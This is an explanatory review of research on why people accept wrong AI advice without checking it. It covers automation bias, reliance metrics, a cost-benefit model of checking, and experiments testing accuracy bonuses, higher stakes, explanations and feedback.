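# Do incentives, accountability and immediate feedback stop people from accepting AI errors?

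## What is uncritical reliance on AI, and how is it measured?

Uncritical reliance on AI means accepting an AI system's answer without checking whether it is right. The problem arises wherever a person makes the final decision about a machine's output, such as when a doctor reads a scan alongside diagnostic software, a programmer reviews code that a model wrote, or an official signs a decision that a program drafted. The person is there partly to catch the machine's mistakes. Psychologists who study aviation have known since the 1990s that people miss many of those mistakes, including ones they could have caught, and experiments with chatbots now show the same thing. Checking takes time and effort, so skipping it is sometimes reasonable. People also reject correct advice, so making them more suspicious does not necessarily make them more accurate.

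Researchers and employers have tried four main remedies. They pay people for accuracy, usually with a bonus for each correct final answer. They make people accountable, so that people expect to justify either their result or how they reached it to someone who can reward or punish them. They give item-level feedback, which tells people immediately after each answer whether it was right. They also build checks into the workflow. Some checks add friction, such as a delay or a required first answer, to slow acceptance of the AI's output. Friction that makes people think about the case before or while seeing the AI's advice is called cognitive forcing. Other checks use seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted in the work to test reviewers and show them what they missed.

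### The kinds of error

Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice when checking it, or using one's own judgement, would have done better. For example, a pharmacist might use software that screens each prescription and recommends approving or stopping it. The pharmacist overrelies on the software if they approve a dangerous combination of drugs because the software passed it, although the patient's record shows the danger. Underreliance is rejecting correct AI advice, such as when the software correctly recommends stopping a prescription and the pharmacist lets it through anyway. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

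Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, as when the pharmacist stops reading patient records because the software usually flags whatever matters. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it (the software raises no alert about an allergy, and the pharmacist never looks for one). It also leads to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid (the software says to halve a dose, and the pharmacist does so although the chart shows that the full dose is correct). *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist told pilots facing an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. 75% of them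 made the commission error of complying, while 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

Jovchevski and colleagues also separate a weak form of automation bias, in which people never consult the evidence that contradicts the machine, from a strong form, in which they see that evidence and follow the machine anyway. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. A bonus or a forced pause might well get people to look at the evidence, but it is less clear how either would help those who have already seen it and chosen to follow the machine.

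### Counting reliance

Two rates describe how a person treats AI advice. The follow rate is the share of correct AI answers that the person accepts. For example, a pharmacist who accepts 45 of 50 correct AI verdicts has a follow rate of 90%. The override rate is the share of wrong AI answers that the person rejects. If the same pharmacist rejects two of ten wrong verdicts, the override rate is 20%. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured both rates in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. They gave participants reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others with a tempting mistake. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its correct answers and overrode 20.2% of its wrong ones.

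An overall acceptance rate is much less informative because it doesn't separate correct advice from wrong advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and a person who accepts two thirds of its advice. If the person rejects only the wrong advice, every final decision is right. If they reject only correct advice, a third of the decisions are right.

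Researchers also disagree about which cases should count as overreliance. Suppose the pharmacist would have made the same mistake without the software. The traditional view, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) call it in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, still counts accepting the wrong advice as overreliance. A stricter view excludes this case because the advice changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the stricter view and counts overreliance only when a person starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly defines reliance only for cases where the person and the AI recommend different things. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took the traditional view, ten took the stricter one, and two used a third scheme that tracks whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

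The stricter count depends on knowing whether someone switched, so the experimenter has to collect an answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 papers did. But requiring a first answer is a form of friction, so experiments that use this count already apply one of the remedies. The count also misses people who had no initial opinion but could have found the error by checking, a common situation when people ask chatbots questions.

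### From reliance to team accuracy

Neither rate says how good the final decisions are. For that the relevant measure is team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with AI advice. Schöffer et al. (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out formally how reliance and decision quality relate. In the simplest case the relation is

team accuracy = a·f + (1 − a)·c

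where a is the AI's accuracy, f the follow rate and c the share of wrong advice that the person corrects. The first term counts right advice that the person keeps, and the second counts wrong advice that the person repairs.

Take 100 cases and an AI that is right in 80 of them.

| Follow rate (f) | Share of wrong advice corrected (c) | Right advice kept | Wrong advice corrected | Right decisions out of 100 |
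|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| 0.90 | 0.42 | 72 | 8.4 | about 80 |
| 0.84 | 0.42 | 67.2 | 8.4 | about 76 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Raising the correction rate from 20% to 42% adds about four right decisions per 100. The gain disappears if the same remedy also makes people warier of good advice, so that the follow rate falls from 90% to 84%. With this AI, each percentage point of follow rate is worth 0.8 of a decision and each point of correction only 0.2, so a remedy must raise the correction rate by four points to make up for each point it takes off the follow rate. In general, this ratio is a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy, so it rises as the AI improves. The last row of the table shows that a person who accepts everything does about as well as one who catches 42% of the errors but rejects a tenth of the good advice.

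The formula assumes that a person who rejects right advice gives a wrong answer, which is always true when there are only two options. In open-ended work such as drafting or programming, a person can reject a sound answer and write another sound one, so the formula can underestimate the team's performance. A person who rejects wrong advice may still give a wrong answer, which is why c can be lower than the override rate. Across three experiments by Shaw and Nave, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, corrected it 19.7% of the time, and replaced its answer with another wrong one 7.1% of the time.

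Complementarity means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a bird-identification task in which people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. To beat the AI, a person has to correct more of its answers than they change from right to wrong. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and the person follows 90% of those right answers, they get eight wrong, so they must correct more than eight of the AI's 20 errors.

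People often fall well short of that. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict followed 67.8% of its right advice and overrode 43.8% of its wrong advice. They overrode wrong advice more often than participants in the chatbot experiment, but the formula still gives a team accuracy of only 61.8%, far below the 75% they would have reached by always agreeing with the AI. Over the whole experiment, participants overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%.

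A second group in the same experiment saw separate verdicts drawn from the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation. Team accuracy rose to 66.9% because this group followed right advice more often (77.4%). Its override rate was 35.4%, so it caught, if anything, fewer errors. Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, point out that blindly following an AI more often can raise accuracy even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. A higher score therefore cannot show by itself that a remedy has made people better at finding mistakes. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, concluded from 35 studies that explanations may make AI more acceptable to users but often do too little to improve their decisions.

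### The same pattern before modern AI

Researchers studied uncritical reliance on automation before chatbots existed. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on research for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a 486 personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while pressing the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students worked with an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response.

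The aid handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong directive on the other six. Skitka told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could have caught every failure by checking them. On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and 23.1% followed all six.

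Yet the aided students scored higher overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid was right, they got 83.03 correct and the unaided students got 71.85, a gain that outweighed the new errors. In the formula, a is 0.88, f is 83.03/88 or about 0.94, and c is 5.64/12 or 0.47, which gives 88.67%. A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so the aided students did barely better than the aid alone, even though they had accurate instruments on the screen.

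The aid announced 94% of events, but the students estimated about 81% on average, so excessive trust in the aid does not seem to fully explain their errors. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it gives some initial reason to think accountability could help.

### Teams against their better member

Skitka's students did about as well as their aid, but the average human–AI team in later research did worse than its better member. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07).

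The average combines gains and losses. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. The formula implies that people in that task overrode right advice more often than they corrected wrong advice, so a remedy that lowered acceptance of both equally would have increased the loss. Results also varied by type of task. The combination did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), while the estimate for creating content was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

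This baseline may not fully apply to current systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss did not appear in the 2022–23 studies taken alone, which might have meant that the problem was fading, but a much larger update suggests that it persists. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and uses 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself, and removing outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with only small human audits of their work.

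Both analyses average over the conditions experimenters chose, which gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants were told the correct answers. Compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone, human–AI teams looked somewhat better with such feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), although neither estimate was credibly different from zero. None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so the difference could come from something else about those ten.

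## Why would a sensible person accept AI advice without checking it?

Working out a case yourself takes time and attention, and the extra accuracy may not be worth the effort to you. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, built a simple model of this trade-off to predict when a user would accept a recommendation without checking it, because they wanted to train AI systems for use in teams. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, later used the model to explain overreliance. They showed that people who know exactly how reliable they and the AI are can still be better off accepting the AI's answer when it is worse than their own would be.

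### The accept-or-solve model

A person sees the AI's recommendation on a case and knows the probability, P_AI, that it is right. They can accept it, or they can ignore it and solve the case themselves, in which case they are right with probability P_H. A right answer earns a reward γ and a wrong one costs a penalty β. Solving also costs λ in effort, while accepting is free. The expected payoffs are

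accept: P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β = P_AI·(γ + β) − β

solve: P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ = P_H·(γ + β) − β − λ

The person accepts when the first payoff is at least as large as the second. The two −β terms cancel, and dividing by γ + β leaves

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The sum γ + β is how much better off the person is being right than wrong. The fraction λ/(γ + β) is therefore how much accuracy they will give up to avoid the work.

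Suppose a worker earns 4 cents for a right answer, loses 2 cents for a wrong one, would give up 1 cent to avoid the effort of solving a case, and is right 85% of the time when they do solve. A right answer is worth 6 cents more than a wrong one, so avoiding the effort makes up for a drop in accuracy of 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. The worker therefore accepts any advice that is at least about 68% reliable. If the advice is 70% reliable, accepting it earns 2.2 cents on average, while solving earns 3.1 cents, or 2.1 after subtracting 1 cent for effort. Over 100 cases, the worker who accepts everything gets 70 right instead of 85 but is still 10 cents better off once effort is counted.

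This is a good choice for the worker but possibly a terrible one for the employer, who may lose far more than 2 cents on each of the 15 extra mistakes. The gap can also be larger. Bansal and colleagues describe a person whose own answers are never wrong, but who still accepts advice that has a one in four chance of being wrong when the reward and penalty are 1 each and the effort cost is 0.5.

### A bonus that repays the effort

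Holstein and colleagues add a bonus, θ, which the person receives only for solving a case themselves and getting it right. The expected payoff from solving rises by θ·P_H, and the condition for accepting becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

If the bonus θ equals λ/P_H, the last term is zero and the person accepts only when the AI is at least as reliable as they are. In the example, this bonus is 1/0.85, or about 1.18 cents. It has to be a little more than the 1 cent of effort because the worker earns it on only 85% of the cases they solve, which averages out to 1 cent per case.

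A bonus that is too large causes the opposite problem. At 2 cents, the threshold rises to about 97%, so the worker turns down advice that is 95% reliable to do work that is 85% reliable. The right size is hard to set because, as Holstein and colleagues point out, effort and individual accuracy are difficult to observe and vary between people and tasks. The employer also has to know whether the worker or the AI solved the case. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, some participants claimed the bonus while handing in the AI's answer.

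### Where the remedies enter

Each remedy changes a different part of the condition. The table shows how some of them affect the same worker, who initially accepts advice that is at least 68% reliable.

| Change | Part of the model | Least reliable advice the worker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 68% |
| Reward and penalty double | γ + β rises from 6 to 12 cents | 77% |
| Reward and penalty grow tenfold | γ + β rises to 60 cents | 83% |
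| Solving takes half the effort | λ falls to 0.5 cents | 77% |
| Accepting requires a wait that costs the worker 0.5 cents | the effort saved falls to 0.5 cents | 77% |
| Bonus of 1.18 cents for solving correctly | θ | 85% |
| Feedback shows the worker is right 75% of the time, not 85% | P_H | 58% |

Higher stakes move the threshold closer to the worker's own accuracy of 85%, but it never reaches 85% as long as solving takes any effort. Accountability for results works like a higher penalty, because a wrong answer also leads to an awkward conversation. Accountability for the process is closer to a bonus, although it rewards effort whether or not the answer is right. A forced wait makes accepting slower without making solving easier, so accepting saves less effort.

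Feedback corrects the worker's beliefs, which can lead them to accept more advice or less. A worker who learns that they are less accurate than they thought should accept more. But if they thought the AI was 70% reliable when it was only 60% reliable, feedback on its answers would lower their estimate below the threshold for accepting its advice, and they would start solving the cases themselves.

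### Checking instead of solving

The model has only two options, but real work usually has a third, which is to check the AI's answer and accept it if it passes. Checking an answer can take much less effort than finding one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a maze. Finding a way through may mean trying every branch, but someone who is given a path only has to follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

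Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, add this option to a similar model. Their worker can put some effort into checking the AI's answer, finds a share φ of its errors, and redoes the cases where they find one. If the worker never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one, accuracy is

P_AI + (1 − P_AI)·φ·P_H

If the 85% reliable worker checks the 70% reliable AI's answers and finds 80% of the errors, accuracy is about 90%, which is better than either manages alone. Checking is then better for the worker than blind acceptance as long as each check costs less than about 0.98 cents, which is nearly the cost of solving the case from scratch. If the worker finds only 40% of the errors, accuracy is about 80% and a check is worth at most about half a cent. So whether a sensible person checks depends heavily on how good they are at finding errors.

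Huang and colleagues prove that workers in their model either do the task by hand, hand it to the AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. The borders between these groups are sharp, so a small difference in checking ability can move a worker from one group to another. Workers who are poor at checking can produce less value for the employer than they did before they had the AI, even if they have no bias or false beliefs.

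They illustrate the model with one clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray readings. A reading counted as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. By that standard, the clinician was right on 44.7% of 38 cases when working alone, the AI on 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI on 39.5%. Using the AI also cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. In the model, these results correspond to a clinician who saved time and caught about 9% of the AI's errors. Losing some accuracy while saving time is the kind of trade-off the model describes, but one clinician and 38 cases can't confirm it.

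*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of attention. In the paper, people see the advice first and then decide how much effort to put into gathering their own information. Advice can make their final decisions worse because they gather less information in response.

Easy checks are also rarer than one might expect from the maze. If an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend, there is no path to trace. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 comparisons from earlier studies of AI explanations. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, the human–AI team outperformed both the person and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 it did not, and in the remaining three it outperformed both even without the explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, already knowing the results, so their tally is suggestive but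 not a proper test.

### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran the first direct tests of this cost-benefit account for AI advice with explanations. At the time, several studies had found that explanations did not stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers, and some researchers attributed this to cognitive bias. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected instead that checking the explanations had taken about as much work as doing the tasks.

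In five online experiments, a total of 731 participants looked at a maze and chose which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit. People in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time alone, so they were about as accurate as the AI. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Participants practised with feedback and then did the main task without it. The measure of overreliance was the share of wrong suggestions participants accepted.

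The first experiment (340 participants) varied the size of the maze. Without a highlighted path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in 25×25 mazes than in 10×10 ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance in 50×50 mazes, the hardest to solve (estimated effect 1.74, 95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76; the effect is a statistical model coefficient, not a percentage). In an exploratory analysis, accuracy in the 50×50 mazes also rose with highlighting.

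Next they made the explanation harder to use by giving some participants the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right...") instead of a highlighted line. The list contained the same information, but people who got it accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and did no better than people with no explanation. A third, exploratory experiment made the explanation easier to use by turning the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group had only 15 people.

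In the fourth experiment, 114 participants each did half of their large mazes for 1 cent per right answer and the other half for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate (0.93, interval 0.41 to 1.46). The highlighted path had a larger estimated effect in the same experiment (2.47, interval 1.72 to 3.36), so making errors easy to see seems to have prevented more of them from being accepted than paying fifty times as much. Only the pay result isolates the effect of the value of being right, because a larger maze is harder to solve and also makes people less accurate, and either would lead them to accept more advice.

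The last experiment measured how much participants valued the explanations. They chose repeatedly between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits, and the smaller amount was adjusted until they had no clear preference. Participants gave up more credits when an explanation saved them more work: about 17 more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

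Mazes suit this theory unusually well, though. Vasconcelos and colleagues report in an appendix that they first ran two experiments with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped both early because the effects did not look large. They think the longer passages were too easy to skim for the task to take much effort. That may be right, but the clear results still come from a task chosen after a more ordinary one had not produced them.

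### Later tests

*Guided By AI* (2024) also found a link between difficulty and reliance in a very different task, exploring data. People used more AI suggestions when the task was harder, although the suggestions were less accurate than in the easy task. Few of the suggestions they accepted were irrelevant in either task (2.97% in the hard one and 1.45% in the easy one).

The evidence on stakes is mixed. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about small visual details in films, chosen so that the chatbot's advice was nearly always wrong. In one experiment with 843 participants, some earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder at every question. As the model predicts, they asked for advice less often than participants with nothing at stake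 (on 4.53 questions rather than 5.27) and got more answers right (16% rather than 11%). But people with no access to the chatbot got 27% right under the same stakes, so the money closed only about a third of the gap in accuracy.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) found that people with more at stake were no more accurate overall and made more mistakes when an AI was wrong. Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures, with help from an AI that was right on 28 of 40. One group had a £1.50 bonus to lose and read that the disease was mild. The other had £4.50 to lose, needed higher accuracy to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening. The high-stakes group also took longer over each picture. The experiment had only 52 participants, and the bonus depended on the whole session rather than on each decision. Still, Johnson plausibly suggests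 that people under pressure fell back on the AI because the pictures were hard to judge themselves. Higher stakes can make people try harder, but this only helps if trying harder makes them more accurate.

Making AI answers easier to check has also failed to help in some settings. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people answering questions with a chatbot still relied on it when it was wrong, even though they could also search the web. Those who consulted further AI sources were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools for checking AI answers against a source document. Participants who got an explanation written by a language model accepted more of the answers than those who got only the document, including when an answer combined several pieces of information and was hard to check. They may have accepted the explanation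 to avoid the harder work of checking the answer themselves.

### Costly effort or mistaken trust?

A rival explanation is that people accept wrong advice because they overestimate the AI or underestimate themselves. The model can represent such people by using their beliefs in place of the true probabilities. Suppose the worker from the example believes that the AI is right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Since they think they are right 85% of the time themselves, they would accept its advice even if solving the problem took no effort. Raising the reward and penalty, even tenfold, would change nothing, because the accuracy they require of the AI never rises above 85%. Telling them the AI's true record would change their mind, because 60% is below the 68% they require at the original stakes.

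The two explanations therefore call for different remedies. If people accept the advice to save effort, higher stakes and easier checking should help, while information about the AI's accuracy should do little for people who already know it. If they accept it because they trust the AI too much, information about its accuracy should help, and higher stakes and easier checking should do little. Saving effort also explains the weak form of automation bias better than the strong form, in which people have already seen the evidence against the machine's advice.

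The pay result from the mazes is good evidence that effort matters, since the same people saw the same AI at both rates and had no obvious reason to trust it less for 50 cents. Skitka's flight-simulator students underrated their aid and still missed many of its failures, which also suggests that effort matters. But Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately kept trust out of their experiments. They never told participants how accurate the AI was, gave no feedback during the main task, and reminded people that they could reject its suggestions. Their experiments therefore can't show how large a part mistaken trust plays elsewhere.

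Other results are hard to explain by effort alone. In *The Decision to Verify*, a warmer conversational style led people to agree more with the chatbot when it was wrong, even though a friendly tone doesn't change the reward for a right answer or the effort needed to find one. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) estimates that people give AI advice more weight when they believe the AI is more accurate. It also describes a 2025 study by Caplin and colleagues in which people of equal ability benefited differently from AI help depending on how well they judged their own ability.

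The film questions offer a sharper test, because participants could always answer "I don't know", which takes no more effort than copying the chatbot's answer. In the experiments with stakes, participants lost 10 cents for a wrong answer but nothing for declining. Someone who cares about the money should therefore prefer the chatbot's answer only if they think it is more likely right than wrong. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, so getting it took no effort. Participants with money at stake declined to answer only 7% of the time, compared with 39% for those without AI, and got 14% right. They lost about 6.5 cents per question, when they would have lost nothing by declining every one. Many of them must have greatly overrated the advice or been very reluctant to admit ignorance. Marcoccia and colleagues say that their data do not yet separate trust from effort or from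 the effect of a fluent answer.

People can also overestimate how much effort AI saves them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,691 people doing short tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5, and on the easier tasks it made them 10 seconds slower. Their estimates of how long the tasks would take alone were about right, but they thought using the chatbot would take half as long as it did. Experience didn't correct this. People who had just been assigned to use the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and were more inclined to think it saved time. Yu and colleagues measured the decision to use AI rather than the decision to check it, but if people similarly overestimate the effort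 saved by not checking, some skip checks that would have taken little effort.

To tell whether people accept AI advice to save effort or because they mistakenly trust it, an experimenter needs to know what each person believes before they see the advice. The lie-detection experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) shows that this is feasible. Some participants estimated the AI's accuracy before seeing any of its guesses, with pay that depended on their estimates, and their answers were similar to those of participants who gave unpaid estimates at the end. If an experimenter also asked people to estimate their own accuracy, those who rated the AI below themselves but still accepted its advice would probably be saving effort, while those who wrongly rated it above themselves would be showing mistaken trust. Varying the pay for some groups and telling others the AI's true accuracy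 would then show which has more effect on what people accept.

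## Do accuracy bonuses help people catch AI errors?

If people accept wrong advice partly to save effort, paying them for right answers should make them check more. Researchers who study decisions made with AI often pay such bonuses but rarely test their effect. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, but only a few varied it, and their results were mixed. One found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect people's trust in an AI.

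In other experiments, bonuses often changed how much people relied on AI, though sometimes in the opposite direction to the one intended. They improved people's final decisions much less consistently.

### Paying people to solve the task themselves

Holstein and colleagues tested the bonus from their accept-or-solve model on 180 online participants. Each participant had five minutes to sort up to 30 photographs, distorted with visual noise, into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's label and confidence level. They could accept the label or solve the photograph themselves on a separate screen, which showed all 16 categories but not the AI's label.

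The set contained ten photographs on which people usually do better than the AI, ten on which the AI does better, and ten on which they do about equally well. Over the whole set, people and the AI should each have been right about half the time when working alone. Sixty participants worked under each of three pay schemes, all worth at most £1.80:

- With no bonus, a right answer earned 6p however the participant reached it.
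- With the fixed bonus, a right answer earned 3p, plus another 3p if the participant had chosen to solve the photograph.
- With the targeted bonus, a right answer earned 3p, plus 6p for solving, but only on the half of the photographs where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
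| Right answers, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Right answers where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Right answers where they do about equally well | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Chose "solve", then gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs finished in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

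Both bonuses made participants accept far fewer of the AI's labels, but mostly on photographs where the AI does better than people. On photographs where people do better, participants accepted only 22.1% of the AI's labels without a bonus, so there was little overreliance to reduce. The fixed bonus lowered this to 15.4% and the targeted bonus to 13.1%. Where the AI does better, the fixed bonus lowered acceptance from 73.4% to 29.7% and the targeted bonus lowered it to 52.3%.

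Accuracy on those photographs didn't fall with it, probably because many participants chose "solve" and then entered the AI's label anyway, which Holstein and colleagues call gaming. The participant remembers the label, clicks through to the next screen and picks it again to collect the bonus. The measure somewhat overstates gaming, since people who really study a photograph will often agree with the AI, and those who solve more photographs will agree with it more often. But participants also described gaming on purpose. One wrote that they would tend to solve the task to get the bonus even if the AI's recommendation was correct.

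The fixed bonus was also far too large. Holstein and colleagues set it so that solving everything and accepting everything would pay the same. They assumed that a participant who solved everything would take 20 seconds per photograph, finish 15, get half of them right and earn 45p, as would a participant who accepted all 30 labels. But participants with the fixed bonus finished about 27 photographs while solving most of them. At 50% accuracy, solving 27 photographs pays 81p, so participants had a strong reason to choose "solve" even when they thought the AI was right.

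### Did accuracy really improve?

Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved team accuracy. The difference was one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. They report a t-value of 5.04, which is the difference divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). Researchers usually treat t-values above about 2 as statistically significant, so 5.04 would make chance a very unlikely explanation.

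With 60 people in each group, the t-value is about 5.5 times the difference between the group means, measured in standard deviations (√(60/2) ≈ 5.5). A difference of 0.09 therefore gives a t-value of about 0.5, which could easily arise by chance.

The tenfold gap seems to come from how the analysis weighted participants. Some finished more photographs than others, so their scores were more precise, and Holstein and colleagues reasonably wanted these scores to count for more. They gave each participant a weight of

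n / (p(1 − p))

where n is the number of photographs finished and p is the share of right answers. For someone who finished 25 photographs and got 64% right, the weight is about 109. Weights like these should only determine how much each participant counts relative to the others. But if the test treats a weight of 109 as 109 separate people, each group of 60 appears to contain about 6,500. A difference of 0.09 standard deviations then gives a t-value of about 5, almost exactly the reported figure, so this is probably what happened.

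The more promising result, on photographs where people do better than the AI, has the same problem. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations (an ordinary t-value of about 1.4). The improvement may be real, but chance alone would produce a difference this large fairly often. An experiment of this size can reliably detect only differences of at least about half a standard deviation, or roughly six percentage points in overall accuracy.

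The fall in acceptance is much better supported. The differences were 1.59 standard deviations for the fixed bonus and 1.34 for the targeted one, with ordinary t-values of about 8.7 and 7.3. The weighting probably exaggerates these differences too, because it gives the most weight to people who almost never accepted the AI's label. But averaging across the three kinds of photograph still suggests a large fall in acceptance, from about 48% to 21% with the fixed bonus and to 33% with the targeted one.

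The targeted bonus also slowed people down. They gave about 15.4 right answers in five minutes (photographs finished multiplied by the share of right answers), compared with 16.3 for participants with no bonus. An employer who cared about the amount of correct work might have been better off without the bonus. Participants with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental workload.

### A bonus for fact-checkers

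In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a bonus on more realistic work. Online workers searched the web to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences, taken from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given users, was accurate. Specially trained fact-checkers had already rated the sentences, and their majority vote was treated as the correct answer.

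Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, explains whether the evidence supports each claim and gives a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual workers were right on 75.1%.

Jain and colleagues looked for cases where people could still help by running the AI 50 times on each sentence and measuring how often the valid runs agreed. On 280 sentences, no more than 62% of the valid runs agreed. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, but a majority vote of the workers was right on 71.3%. Using the workers' votes for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The 89.3% figure may slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences.

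They then tried nine ways of showing the AI's work to people checking the less certain sentences. Workers with no AI help were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. Those who saw the search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right on 73.3%. No other version clearly improved accuracy.

Workers who saw only the evidence were more accurate than unaided workers when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against about 61.5%). Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict could copy its answer instead of checking the evidence. They were 86% accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong.

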